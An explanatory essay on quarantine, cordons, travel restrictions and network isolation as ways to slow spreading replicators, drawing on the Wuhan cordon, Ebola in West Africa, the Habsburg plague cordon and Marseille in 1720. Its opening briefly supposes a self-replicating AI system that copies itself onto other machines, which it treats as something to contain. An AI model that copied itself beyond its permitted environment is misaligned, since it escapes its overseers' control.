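# Cutting contact to stop spread: quarantine, travel restrictions, network segmentation and air gaps

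## What does cutting contact do to something that spreads?

A replicator is anything that spreads by making copies of itself in new hosts. The measles virus uses people as hosts. A computer worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without a user's help, uses computers. A self-replicating AI system, meaning a program built around an AI model that can copy itself to other machines and run there, would need rather powerful computers. None of these can spread without contact between hosts. One person has to breathe near another, or one machine has to be able to send data to another. A defender with no vaccine or software patch can therefore still try to cut that contact.

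In *Optimization strategies of human mobility during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Biswas and Mandal (2021) date the first documented cordon sanitaire, a guarded line around a region, to Malta in 1523. They trace the phrase to 1821, when the Duke de Richelieu deployed 30,000 French troops, apparently to keep Barcelona's yellow fever out of France. On 23 January 2020 China imposed a cordon around the centre of the COVID-19 outbreak in Hubei province, and restrictions on movement soon affected almost everyone in the world.

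### The measures

Isolation separates hosts known to carry an infection from the rest, while quarantine separates hosts that may have caught it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page *About Quarantine and Isolation* makes the same distinction for people: isolation is for the sick, and quarantine is for those who were exposed to a disease and may or may not fall ill. The definition of isolation in the *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)*, the treaty on health measures at borders, also covers baggage, containers, vehicles and parcels.

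Other measures apply to whole places. A cordon is a guarded line that stops or filters movement into or out of a region. In protective sequestration, a healthy community closes itself to outsiders before an infection arrives. Travel restrictions reduce or ban journeys between places, with or without guards. A lockdown orders most people to stay at home and most meeting places to close, regardless of who is infected. Epidemiologists call all of these non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), a term for any measure against an epidemic other than drugs and vaccines.

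In computer networks, port blocking drops all traffic addressed to a numbered service on a machine, whether the traffic is malicious or not. Network segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only listed traffic between them. A system with an air gap has no network connection to the outside.

Measures that cut contact can be classified by whether they do so within a population or between populations, and by whether they apply only to infected hosts or to everyone.

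| | Infected or suspect hosts | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a population | Isolation; quarantine of known contacts | Lockdown; closing schools; banning gatherings |
| Between populations | Turning back travellers who test positive | Cordon; travel ban; quarantine of all arrivals; protective sequestration; port blocking at a network's edge; segmentation; air gap |

Some entries fit the table loosely. Quarantine applies to suspected cases, many of which turn out to be healthy, and segmentation builds borders inside what used to be one population. The columns still mark a practical difference, because isolation works only as well as the defender can tell infected hosts from healthy ones, while a lockdown doesn't need that knowledge but restricts everyone. The rows matter because the effect of a cut within a population is calculated differently from the effect of a cut between populations.

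### Inside a population: the threshold

The course of an outbreak inside one population depends on its reproduction number, R, the average number of new hosts that one infected host infects. In its simplest form,

R = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious.

An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. R0 is the value of R before any defence or immunity. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) names the same three factors as the usual ingredients of R0, but warns against treating R0 as a constant of the pathogen, because contact rates vary with how people live. A review it cites found feasible values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3. The paper also points out that R measures how many new cases each case causes, not how quickly they occur. The speed of an outbreak is best expressed as its doubling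 time, the time in which the number of infected hosts doubles.

Suppose a measure removes a fraction x of all contacts and changes nothing else. R then falls to (1 − x) × R0. The outbreak shrinks when R is below 1, which happens when x exceeds 1 − 1/R0.

For R0 = 1.8, the threshold is a 44% cut in contacts. Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011) fitted a similar R0, 1.75, for the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*. For R0 = 3, a value that *Digital proximity tracing on empirical contact networks for pandemic control* takes from the literature for COVID-19, the threshold is 67%. Halving contacts would therefore stop an influenza like that of 2009 but not the early form of COVID-19.

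Cuts in contact that fall short of the threshold still make an outbreak smaller. In the simplest one-population model, which *Travel Bans vs. Other Disease Mitigation Measures* (Borgs, Huang and Zhao, 2025) uses as its baseline, the share r of people whom a large outbreak eventually infects solves the equation 1 − r = e^(−R0 × r). With R0 = 3, that share is 94%. Halving contacts throughout the outbreak, so that R starts at 1.5, lowers it to 58%, which spares more than a third of the population.

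The threshold for x assumes that every contact carries the same risk of transmission, but the risk varies. Closing a park and closing a crowded bar may remove the same number of meetings but very different amounts of transmission, so a 67% fall in some measure of movement may not produce a 67% fall in R.

### Between populations: the delay

Arino (2021), in *Describing, modelling and forecasting the spatial and temporal spread of COVID-19*, divides spread between places into importation, amplification (growth within the new place), exportation and transport. A closed border limits transport but does not slow amplification in the source, so the number of infected people who might get through the border keeps growing for as long as the outbreak does.

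The daily flow of infected travellers is proportional to the traffic multiplied by the number of infected people in the source. If a leaky barrier cuts the traffic by a fraction x, the source needs 1/(1 − x) times as many infections to send out the same flow. If infections there are doubling at a steady rate, the barrier delays that flow by log2(1/(1 − x)) doubling times.

Gautreau, Barrat and Barthélemy (2008), in *Global disease spread*, give the formal version for two cities. If the first city has N inhabitants, its outbreak grows at rate λ and w people travel to the second city per day, the first infected traveller arrives on average after (1/λ) × [ln(Nλ/w) − γ] days, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.58. Cutting travel by a fraction x changes w to (1 − x)w, which raises the average by ln(1/(1 − x))/λ. The doubling time is ln 2/λ, so the added delay is again log2(1/(1 − x)) doubling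 times. It does not depend on the size of the first city or on how busy the route was before the cut.

| Cut in traffic | Delay in doublings | At a 5-day doubling time | At an 8.5-second doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 5 days | 8.5 seconds |
| 90% | 3.3 | 17 days | 28 seconds |
| 99% | 6.6 | 33 days | 56 seconds |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 50 days | 85 seconds |

A respiratory epidemic might plausibly double every five days, while the Slammer worm of 2003 doubled about every 8.5 seconds early on. The same 99% barrier delays the epidemic by about a month and the worm by less than a minute.

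Cutting contact by 90% delays spread by 3.3 doublings. Going from 90% to 99% adds another 3.3, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. Cuts that look drastic can therefore have modest effects. Arino reports that on 16 April 2020, US airport security screened 3.63% as many passengers as on the matching day of 2019. If the number of infected travellers had fallen in the same proportion, the delay would have been 4.8 doublings, or 24 days at a five-day doubling time.

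Simulations of influenza agree with the formula fairly well. In *The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza*, with R at 1.5, cutting the number of intending travellers from 400 a day to 100 raises the median delay from 57 days to 66, and cutting it further to 10 a day raises the delay to 83. The first cut equals two halvings and adds nine days, and the second equals 3.3 halvings and adds 17, so each halving adds about five days. For the 2009 pandemic, Bajardi and colleagues calculate that the observed 40% fall in air traffic to and from Mexico delayed the first imported case elsewhere by less than three days, and that a 90% fall would have delayed it by about two weeks. Both results are roughly what a doubling time of four days would give.

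These are averages, and the actual arrival time depends a good deal on chance. In the model of Gautreau and colleagues, the arrival time follows a Gumbel distribution whose standard deviation here is about 1.9 doubling times, while halving the traffic delays the average arrival by only one doubling time.

### When the formula fails

The derivation assumes that the source outbreak is growing exponentially, that its cases are numerous but still a small share of the population, and that travel is rare. It also assumes that the barrier is in place before the first infected traveller crosses, and that x is the share of infected crossings stopped across all routes.

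Modellers have studied late closure the most. Borgs and colleagues prove that, when two communities are linked by travel, by the time an outbreak is noticeable in the first, travellers have already brought enough infections to the second to sustain growth there. A travel ban at that point has a negligible effect on the outbreak's final size, but cutting transmission inside the second community still works. *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (Arino, Djuikem and Hurford, 2026) simulates different triggers for a travel ban. A complete ban triggered by the importing region's first detected case started on day 73 on average, and prevented less infection than a ban triggered when the exporting region had detected more than 60 cases.

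Something like this may explain an estimate from early 2020. *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics of Novel Coronavirus* estimates that the collapse of travel within mainland China reduced exported cases by 70.4% between 28 January and 7 February, but delayed a major epidemic in Japan by a median of only two days. The formula gives a delay of 1.8 doublings for a cut of that size. But Japan had reported its first imported case on 16 January, so the cut came too late to delay the first arrival.

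Travel restrictions delay an epidemic much less when some routes stay open. *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza*, a systematic review, includes a model of Hong Kong in which, at R0 = 1.4, a 99% cut in air, land and sea travel delays the epidemic's peak by three months. If sea travel stays open, the delay is three and a half weeks, and if only air travel is cut, it is two weeks at most. Filters that miss some carriers have a similar weakness. In simulations by Arino and colleagues, testing travellers before departure made no visible difference to the importing region's epidemic, however good the test was, because people still incubating the disease tested negative.

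Two other failures favour the defender. Exponential growth in the source eventually ends because susceptible hosts run out or people there push R below 1. After that, the source has only a limited number of infected travellers left to send, and a tight barrier may stop all of them, so that the destination avoids the outbreak instead of only delaying it. The useful quantity here is the regional reproduction number, which is the number of new regions each infected region infects. *Eliminating COVID-19* (2020) shows that this number falls in direct proportion to travel, not logarithmically, and that a travel cut combined with distancing can decide whether an outbreak is eliminated. Bajardi and colleagues are more pessimistic about air travel, because a few airports have so many connections that the regional number stays above 1 unless R0 is very low or the cut is extreme.

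The other favourable case is a receiving population whose own R is already below 1. Each imported case then starts a chain that dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, including the import, or two cases when R is 0.5. Halving the number of imported cases therefore halves the resulting infections. *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework* reports that infected arrivals make a significant difference when there is little or no infection inside the country, but very little once local cases far outnumber them.

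### Whether a delay is worth having

The value of a delay depends first on what people do with the time. The two weeks that Bajardi and colleagues calculate for a 90% cut in travel would have let countries step up surveillance and move resources, but not develop and distribute a vaccine. Arino and colleagues report that Tuvalu had no COVID-19 case, even in border quarantine, until 20 May 2022. It had vaccinated its population well before then, so people had some protection when the infection arrived. A 56-second warning about a computer worm is useful only to an automatic defence.

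The effect also depends on how leaky the barrier is, and because the relationship is logarithmic, partial measures achieve little. Arino and colleagues find the same pattern for quarantine on arrival. In their simulations, it reduces infections substantially only when it begins early and prevents more than about 80% of transmission from arrivals.

The effect also depends on how long the barrier can stay up. Lifting a 99% cut after 33 days, with nothing else changed, immediately raises the flow of infected travellers a hundredfold, to the level it would have reached with no barrier. Biswas and Mandal describe models in which lifting restrictions early produces a second peak. Making a leaky barrier slightly tighter can't extend the delay indefinitely. Thirty-three doublings, which take 165 days at a five-day doubling time, would turn one case into more than the world's population, so exponential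 growth must end well before then, and the formula stops applying when it does. A delay as long as Tuvalu's two years requires a border that catches practically every infected arrival, or a population in which the few who get through don't start an outbreak.

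## Can a cordon hold an outbreak inside its source region?

A cordon around the source of an outbreak protects every place outside it at once, which no border further away can do. But it contains the outbreak only if nearly all the infected people are still inside when it closes. China ran the largest test of a cordon on 23 January 2020, when it closed Wuhan, a city of 11 million. COVID-19 got out anyway, and two groups using different methods estimate that the cordon delayed its arrival elsewhere in China by about three days. It is much less clear how many cases the cordon prevented.

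### The closure of Wuhan

On 31 December 2019 health authorities reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, the largest transport hub in Central China. The Lunar New Year fell on 25 January, and people in China typically make about 3 billion trips in the 40 days around it. *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) counts 4.3 million people who left Wuhan between 11 January and the city's closure. *Epidemiologic Characteristics, Transmission Chain, and Risk Factors of Severe Infection of COVID-19* cites an estimate of about 5 million.

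At 10 a.m. on 23 January the authorities stopped all transport in and out of Wuhan, and over the next few days they extended the ban to the rest of Hubei province. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Transportation control and epidemic containment* that the order also stopped buses, the subway and ferries within the city. Because this cut contact between residents, the order was a lockdown as well as a cordon.

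On the same day, China raised its national health emergency to the highest level. Tian and colleagues found that all 342 cities they studied closed schools and isolated suspected and confirmed patients, while 64% banned gatherings and closed entertainment venues, and 40% suspended their own public transport. For Wuhan, the review *Effective public health measures to mitigate the spread of COVID-19* lists home quarantine and compulsory masks from 23 January, quarantine and treatment in central facilities from 2 February, and a survey of the whole community from 17 February.

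The cordon sharply reduced travel. In *The effect of travel restrictions on the geographical spread of COVID-19*, Quilty, Diamond and colleagues (2020) used phone locations to estimate that average daily departures fell by 92.7%, from 345,000 in the 23 days before the closure to 25,300 in the 23 days after it. Departures fell by 30.2% over the same part of the 2019 holiday season.

### Why the delay was so short

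Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*, simulated the outbreak with a model that divides the world into more than 3,200 populations around airports and other hubs, and moves people between them using real travel data. They fitted the model to the cases other countries found in travellers, and estimated an R0 of 2.57 and a doubling time of 4.2 days. Their median estimate for 22 January, the day before the closure, was 117,584 infections in Wuhan and 7,474 in the rest of mainland China.

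About 94% of the infections were still in Wuhan when the cordon began, but the 7,474 outside needed only four doublings, or about 17 days, to become as numerous as those in Wuhan had been. The cordon did not slow their growth. In the simulation, it delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by about three days and reduced the number of infections there by about 10% by 31 January.

Tian and colleagues estimated nearly the same delay from case reports. They recorded the day each city found its first case and fitted a regression that adjusted for location, population and travel volume. The cordon was associated with an average delay of 2.91 days in the virus's arrival (95% confidence interval 2.54 to 3.29). The virus had already been spreading fast. It reached 262 cities within 28 days, whereas the 2009 H1N1 influenza took 132 days to reach as many. More cities reported their first case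 on 23 January, the day of the closure, than on any other day.

Quilty and colleagues modelled the spread of infection in Beijing, Chongqing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen. In their model, each infected arrival starts a random chain of infections in which most people infect nobody and a few infect many. Sustained transmission probably began in all four cities between 1 and 8 January. They estimated that by the time Wuhan closed, Beijing had received a median of 465 infected travellers and had about 4,000 local infections. The cordon reduced infected arrivals to fewer than one a day within two days, but the number of new infections in the four cities hardly changed.

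These figures are very uncertain (the range for Beijing's local infections is 1,410 to 25,467), and there were many more local cases in Shenzhen in the simulations than in an observational study of its province. Quilty and colleagues suggest that testing there concentrated on travellers and missed people who had caught the virus locally. Their results are more mixed for cities with fewer than 7 million inhabitants. Infected travellers reached those cities later, so the cordon may have delayed or prevented some outbreaks there.

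The virus had also left China. Arino lists the first ten countries to report an imported case, and in nine of them the traveller had landed before 23 January.

### Travel limits need lower transmission

The cordon reduced spread to other countries more than to other Chinese cities, at least briefly. Chinazzi and colleagues estimate that about 86% of the cases China exported before the cordon came from Wuhan, and that closing the city reduced exported cases by 77% in early February. But outbreaks were growing in Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen and other cities, which replaced Wuhan as sources. In the model, exported cases rise again after two to three weeks.

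Chinazzi and colleagues then added restrictions on international travel to and from mainland China. With transmission inside China unchanged, other countries would have detected 170 imported cases a day by 1 March if that travel were cut by 40%, and 35 a day if it were cut by 90%. Cutting transmission by a quarter lowered these figures to 26 and 5. A modest reduction in transmission combined with a weak travel restriction therefore led to slightly fewer imported cases than a severe travel restriction alone.

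Lower transmission slows growth at the source in every generation of cases, so its effect compounds, whereas a travel restriction does not slow that growth. In the model, even the 90% cut in travel alone delayed the epidemic in mainland China by no more than two weeks. With transmission also halved, daily imported cases stayed in single digits.

In these simulations, the travel restrictions last until the end of June 2020, but Chinazzi and colleagues doubt that a government could sustain them for that long.

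### How much of the result belonged to the cordon?

China did bring the epidemic under control within weeks. New cases peaked on 31 January outside Hubei and on 4 February inside it. Tian and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to the case reports from each province and used it to estimate what would have happened outside Wuhan by 19 February under different policies:

| Policy | Confirmed cases outside Wuhan |
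|---|---|
| No cordon and no emergency response | 744,000 |
| Cordon only | 202,000 |
| Emergency response only | 199,000 |
| Both (model estimate) | 28,000 |

Each policy alone reduces cases by nearly three-quarters, but under neither one has the epidemic begun to shrink by 19 February. If the two effects simply multiplied, about 54,000 cases would remain with both policies in place. The model gives roughly half that number, so each policy appears to make the other more effective. This is expected if local measures push R below 1, because infections then fall in proportion to imported cases.

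The model estimates R at 0.04 once nearly all the measures were in force, which would mean that 25 infected people together infected one other person. That seems too low for a disease that spreads within households.

Other studies disagree about the size of the cordon's effect. Fang, Wang and Yang (2020), in *Human Mobility Restrictions and the Spread of the Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*, estimate that without it, 347 cities outside Hubei would have had 64.81% more cases. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of population movement on the spread of 2019-nCoV in China*, put the increase at 118% over the following week. The spatial model in *Does lock-down of Wuhan effectively restrict early geographic spread* has the closure preventing 32.46% of cases by 9 February. The estimates are easier to compare as shares of cases prevented:

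| Study | Setting | Cases prevented by the cordon |
|---|---|---|
| Chinazzi and colleagues | Mainland China outside Wuhan, to 31 January; local transmission unchanged | about 10% |
| *Does lock-down of Wuhan effectively restrict early geographic spread* | China, to 9 February | 32% |
| Fang and colleagues | Cities outside Hubei; local measures in place | 39% |
| Zhang and colleagues | China, the following week | 54% |
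| Tian and colleagues | Outside Wuhan, to 19 February; no emergency response | 73% |
| Tian and colleagues | Outside Wuhan, to 19 February; with emergency response | 86% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different dates and settings. An estimate that stops on 31 January includes few of the infections that later travellers would have caused. But the estimates still disagree when the settings match. Quilty and colleagues also simulated local measures strong enough to bring R down to 0.55, and still found that the cordon made no noticeable difference in their four cities, because thousands of residents there already had the virus.

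Fang and colleagues make the most careful attempt to isolate the effect of the order on travel. Even without it, people might have left Wuhan out of panic, stayed at home for fear of infection, or travelled for the holiday. The researchers therefore use difference-in-differences, comparing changes in Wuhan with changes in other cities and in the same weeks of the 2019 lunar calendar. They attribute to the lockdown a 56.35% fall in departures from Wuhan and a 54.15% fall in movement within it. The journal version, *Human mobility restrictions and the spread of the Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020), has nearly the same figures. The estimated effect is much smaller than the raw fall of 92.7%, presumably because many people would have stopped travelling anyway. Under the delay formula for leaky barriers, a 56% cut delays spread by 1.2 doublings, or only about five days, even if the cordon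 closes before the first infected traveller leaves.

Separating the cordon's effect on infections is harder still, because the cordon began on the same day as the national emergency response. In *The effect of human mobility and control measures on the COVID-19 epidemic*, Kraemer, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that the volume of travel out of Wuhan explained 89% of the variation in the size of early outbreaks elsewhere. After 1 February, the link between travel from Wuhan and daily cases weakened, and local conditions explained more. They concluded that the measures together worked, but that their data could not show how much each one contributed.

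The lag between infection and diagnosis adds to the difficulty. Kraemer and colleagues estimate an average of 5.1 days from infection to symptoms and another 4.8 to 6.5 days until confirmation. Fang and colleagues likewise find that arrivals from Hubei had their largest effect on confirmed cases 12 to 14 days later. *Does city lockdown prevent the spread of COVID-19?*, which covers 279 Chinese cities, reports that the daily increase in new cases dropped by about half in the four days after the lockdown, then surged on the fifth. Given the lag, fewer infections could hardly have caused the drop that quickly.

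The fall in transmission inside Wuhan must have come from other measures and from people's own caution, so it is not evidence for the cordon. Biswas and Mandal cite a model in which R in the city dropped from 2.35 one week before the closure to 1.05 one week after it. But a cordon around a city does not reduce contact inside it, and when Chinazzi and colleagues simulated the travel ban alone, Wuhan's epidemic took the same course as it did without the ban.

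Tian and colleagues also found no evidence that the later bans on travel between other cities reduced cases, perhaps because cities imposed them after the virus had arrived. Cities that began any control measures before their first case reported an average of 13.0 cases in the first week of their outbreaks, compared with 20.6 in cities that started later.

### Ebola in West Africa

In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–15, the countries imposing cordons had far less capacity to enforce them or to feed the people inside. In August 2014 Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone announced a cordon around the area where their three borders meet, the epidemic's original centre. By then Ebola had already reached all three capitals.

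Later that month Liberian security forces sealed off West Point, a crowded slum in Monrovia. Residents clashed with them, soldiers opened fire, and a teenage boy died of gunshot wounds. Food prices inside rose sharply. The government lifted the quarantine after ten days.

Sierra Leone's order that everyone stay at home for three days in September was used to search for cases as much as to cut contact. Volunteers went from house to house, explaining the disease and looking for patients. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran several of the region's treatment centres, had warned that such a measure would drive people into hiding and damage their trust in health workers.

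It is hard to credit any of these cordons with ending the epidemic. People with Ebola generally become infectious only once they have symptoms, and many infections came from nursing the sick and washing the dead. Isolating patients, tracing their contacts, burying bodies safely and changing how families cared for relatives all acted directly on those routes. In Liberia, cases began to fall before many of the new treatment units had opened, which suggests that the changes in behaviour mattered a great deal. But all these measures overlapped, so their effects are about as hard to separate as they are for Wuhan.

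### Do people flee a cordon?

If people expect a cordon, some may leave before it closes and take the infection with them. Travel data from Wuhan show little sign of such a last-minute rush. Quilty and colleagues estimate that 1.69 million people left in the three days before the closure, but the Lunar New Year holiday was about to begin, and a similar surge had occurred in 2019. Departures in those three days were 22.5% higher than in the matching days of 2019, compared with 21.7% higher over the whole 23 days before the closure. If the increase in the last three days had also been 21.7%, only about 11,000 fewer people would have left.

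The flight could have been larger than the averages show. The 95% confidence interval for the 21.7% runs from about 10% to 34%, and if the true figure were near 10%, the excess would be about 175,000 people. Rumours of the outbreak may also have raised departures throughout January, in which case the comparison would count some of the flight as normal travel. But Fang and colleagues find that travel in 2020 closely followed the 2019 pattern until 20 January, when experts confirmed that the virus could pass between people.

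A planned cordon could spread an outbreak if people leave before it begins. Quilty and colleagues mention that a leaked plan for restrictions in northern Italy in March 2020 might have driven thousands of people south, though they do not estimate how many carried the virus.

The warning from Médecins Sans Frontières concerned hiding patients, which is a different problem from fleeing the cordon. A family that hides a patient for fear of quarantine stays inside the cordon, but health workers who do not know about the case cannot isolate the patient or trace contacts. The violence at West Point makes that fear easy to understand, although it does not show how many cases people hid.

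Last-minute departures also do more harm in some places than in others. Quilty and colleagues estimate that the holiday added about 60,000 departures from Wuhan a day, yet removing this extra travel from their model made no substantial difference to total infections in the four large cities by 1 February, because those cities already received enough infected travellers in ordinary weeks. Last-minute departures are more dangerous for smaller places that the virus has not yet reached, which are also the places a late cordon still has some chance of protecting.

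## Can a closed border keep an infection out?

A community that an infection has not yet reached can close its own border instead of relying on a cordon around the source. Small towns have kept infections out this way for months, and whole countries for nearly two years. The Habsburg Monarchy did it, with some failures, for more than a century. Other closures came after the infection had arrived, or failed because officials released someone from quarantine too soon.

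### The Habsburg plague cordon

The Habsburg Monarchy, which ruled Austria, Bohemia and Hungary, shared a land border of about 1,800 km with the Ottoman Empire. Bronza (2019) reports in *Austrian Measures for Prevention and Control of the Plague Epidemic* that plague was present on the Ottoman side for 45 years of the eighteenth century in Wallachia and Moldavia, and for 41 years in Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina.

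Most states drew up a cordon when plague approached and took it down afterwards. The Habsburgs issued their first plague rules for the border in 1710 and used temporary cordons for the next fifteen years or so, but plague still reached Vienna in 1712. Each closure also interrupted trade with the Ottomans, which Vienna hoped to expand. Pešalj (2019), in *Monitoring migrations*, argues that this was why the monarchy made the cordon permanent in the late 1720s: with every arrival passing through quarantine, the border could stay open. (The historian Gunther Rothenberg dated the cordon to 1770, which Pešalj considers decades too late.)

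Travellers could enter only at official quarantine stations, of which there were eighteen by the mid-1750s. The station's director asked where they had come from and by which roads, and turned back anyone who had been in contact with people with plague. The rest waited in separate rooms, sometimes shared with others who had arrived the same day. A surgeon looked them over daily from a safe distance. If anyone showed symptoms, the quarantine began again for all the travellers.

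The standard quarantine was 21 days when the Ottoman side was healthy, 28 days when there was some suspicion of plague, and 42 days when plague was close to the border. Vienna could also close stations. Habsburg physicians believed that plague symptoms appeared within 21 days of exposure. They usually appear in about a week, so even the shortest quarantine left a wide margin. Officials still tended to lengthen it. In 1766 the central health authority ordered up to 168 days for cotton and wool during epidemics, then admitted three years later that this was absurd. New rules in 1770 set a maximum of 42 days.

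The rules for goods were based on the theory that plague came from miasma, a poisonous vapour that clung to wool, cotton and fur. The theory was wrong, but the fleas that carry plague can travel in the same materials. Servants at the stations aired, washed or smoked the goods. Letters were commonly smoked too. The servants also tested the cargo on themselves, by putting their arms into bales of wool or sleeping on piles of fur. In February 1768, three servants who had been sleeping on sheep fleeces at Zemun, across the river from Belgrade, caught bubonic plague.

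The length of quarantine depended on news of plague from Ottoman towns, and people had reasons to lie about it. Travellers wanted a shorter wait, and an Ottoman governor concealed an outbreak in 1759 to protect his customs income. Some merchants invented outbreaks because a closed border raised the price of goods they had already brought across. The Habsburgs therefore sent spies. In November 1755 the director of the station at Pančevo sent Dimo Sifkovith around the Balkans disguised as a merchant, with 300 piasters of trading capital to make the disguise believable. Sifkovith returned in January and reported no plague.

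### Guarding the line

Quarantine stations were useless if travellers could walk around them. The border population therefore had to guard the line. These were peasant soldiers, who held land from the state in exchange for military service. They watched from towers placed so that each was visible from the next, and patrolled between them. Pešalj gives an estimate from 1823 of the number of guards needed at each level of alert, and Bronza's rounded figures are similar:

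| Situation | Guards on duty | Guards per km |
|---|---|---|
| No plague reported | 4,179 | 2.3 |
| Plague in distant Ottoman provinces | 6,798 | 3.8 |
| Plague at the border | 10,066 | 5.6 |

Guards usually served for a week at a time, so counting the men travelling to and from their posts about triples the number occupied, to some 30,000 at the highest alert.

The cordon cost the treasury very little. Border soldiers served on it without pay, covered their own expenses, and paid taxes that financed their officers' salaries. In 1817 a soldier in the Gradiška regiment in Slavonia spent an average of 168 days on the cordon and another 94 on other duties, which left little time to farm the land that fed him. The quarantine stations profited from the fees they charged for cleaning goods, making 119,388 guldens in 1821.

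Complete closure was much harder on the border population. When plague spread through Bosnia in 1763, Vienna stopped all traffic with it, which cut off the grain supply of Lika, a poor district at the western end of the border. The health authority knew this would cause shortages but preferred them to plague. By December, with Dalmatia closed off as well, the local commander feared that hungry residents would emigrate to Bosnia or Dalmatia, the places he was trying to keep them away from.

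### How well did the cordon hold?

Habsburg lands had no major outbreaks between the creation of the permanent cordon and the 1737–39 war with the Ottomans. During the war, the Habsburg army retreated and repeatedly had to move its stations and guard posts. Plague spread through Transylvania and the Banat, entered Buda in March 1739, and stopped just short of Lower Austria. After the peace, the monarchy built a new line of stations along the new border.

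Pešalj mentions that the authorities contained a plague outbreak in 1795–96 in Habsburg Srem, just across the river from Ottoman Serbia. Bronza's claim that plague never again appeared in Habsburg territory after 1763, once this system was complete, is therefore too strong. In the 1750s, plague had also reached Transylvania, where armed peasants guarded much of the mountain border. The province's chief plague physician had warned in 1752 that Transylvania was practically an open country for locals who knew the paths. Vienna replaced the peasants with regular border regiments in the 1760s.

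People still crossed illegally even where the guards were better. In 1762 a man from Zemun left his wife and crossed secretly to Belgrade with his lover, and a friend then made several secret crossings to beg him to come home. The authorities learned of this only when the husband returned the following year. Under a decree of 1766, anyone who ignored a warning to return to the main road was to be shot and the body burned.

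The border was therefore never sealed. It probably worked because it stopped the most dangerous traffic, merchants bringing cloth and wool from infected cities. A villager who crossed the river for an evening was less likely to bring back infected fleas. When plague got through, the authorities could put a second cordon around the outbreak, as they did with some success long before anyone knew what caused the disease.

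### Did quarantine drive plague out of Europe?

Plague had started to disappear from western Europe in the 1670s, before the Habsburg cordon began, and Scandinavia and the Baltic were free of it after 1715. The cordon can't explain either change, though quarantine in the ports might. The historian Paul Slack argued in 1981 that quarantine and cordons had cut off the supply of new infections from the east. Andrew Appleby had suggested in 1980 that European rats had become resistant to the disease. Others have credited better housing, a milder strain of the bacterium, or the replacement of the black rat by the brown rat, which lives less closely with people.

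Most of the rival explanations do not easily account for the difference across the Habsburg border. Resistance among rats is unlikely to have stopped at a political frontier, yet plague remained common on the Ottoman side for another century. The Venetian province of Dalmatia also bordered Ottoman Bosnia, but it relied on temporary cordons and on soldiers who escorted merchants to the coast. Pešalj lists epidemics in Dalmatia in 1731, 1733, 1763–64, 1766, 1771 and 1783–84.

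The Ottoman Empire introduced its own quarantine in 1838. Plague had been present almost continuously since the late sixteenth century, but it disappeared from the Balkans in 1840, from Syria in 1842, from Anatolia by about 1843 and from Egypt in 1844, surviving only in a few remote pockets. Its disappearance so soon after quarantine began is hard to attribute to changes in rats or housing.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of quarantine. The war of 1737–39 broke the cordon, but it also sent armies and refugees across the border, which would have spread plague anyway. Plague may also have been weakening in the Ottoman Empire before 1838. Still, the evidence from different places is consistent, and it is reasonable to give quarantine much of the credit in central and south-eastern Europe. The case is weaker for western Europe, which has no neighbouring region without quarantine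 to compare it with.

The long waits may not have been necessary. Adam Chenot, a physician who had observed plague cases at the stations, concluded that the disease spread only through direct contact with the sick or with clothes they had recently worn. Under pressure from Emperor Joseph II, who thought quarantine was damaging trade, the government accepted most of Chenot's proposals in 1785. People now waited 20 days in times of plague, 10 days when it was suspected, and usually not at all when the Ottoman provinces were healthy. The rules for goods stayed the same. The outbreak in Srem came a decade later, but there was no general return of plague. This suggests that good intelligence and the treatment of goods mattered more than holding healthy travellers for weeks.

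The cordon disappeared in stages during the nineteenth century. The University of Graz's *From the plague front to sanitary buffer states* attributes this to the growth of trade and to steamships, which shortened journeys and so made quarantine a much larger share of travel time. The Treaty of Paris ended permanent quarantine on the Danube in 1856, sixteen years after the plague that had justified the cordon disappeared from the Balkans.

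### Marseille, 1720

Marseille had one of the best quarantine systems in Europe, but lost perhaps half its population to plague when officials did not apply it. In May 1720 the *Grand-Saint-Antoine* arrived from the eastern Mediterranean after several people had died on board. It carried valuable cloth for the summer fair at Beaucaire, and some of the cargo belonged to Jean-Baptiste Estelle, one of the city's leading magistrates. Suspect ships usually went to an island offshore, but the health board let the merchants unload the fine cloth at the quarantine station next to the city. The passengers left after a short quarantine. Within weeks people in the poor quarters were dying.

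Historians disagree about how hard Estelle personally pressed for this, but the health board's members came from among the merchants, who had an obvious interest in a quick release. The city also had reason to avoid the word plague, because declaring it would close other ports to its ships. According to *Plague Towns and Monarchy in Early Modern France*, the physicians the government sent to investigate at first supported the town council's insistence that the disease was something else.

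Once the disease was undeniable, the royal council restricted movement first between Marseille and the rest of Provence, then between Provence and the rest of France. Soldiers guarded the cordons, including a stone wall in Vaucluse, with orders to shoot anyone who tried to leave. The plague still spread from Provence to Avignon, the surrounding papal territory and parts of Languedoc, but went no further into France. The soldiers eventually got ahead of the plague because, unlike the disease cordoned off in Wuhan, it travelled slowly enough.

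### Closed towns and islands in 1918

Influenza is harder to keep out than plague because people can pass it on before they feel ill. In 1918 many governments couldn't try to stop it at the border. Tognotti and Dettori (2024) note in *The Socio-Cultural Factors Influencing the Level of Public Compliance* that border controls were unworkable in wartime Italy. But some small, remote or island communities closed themselves off before the virus arrived.

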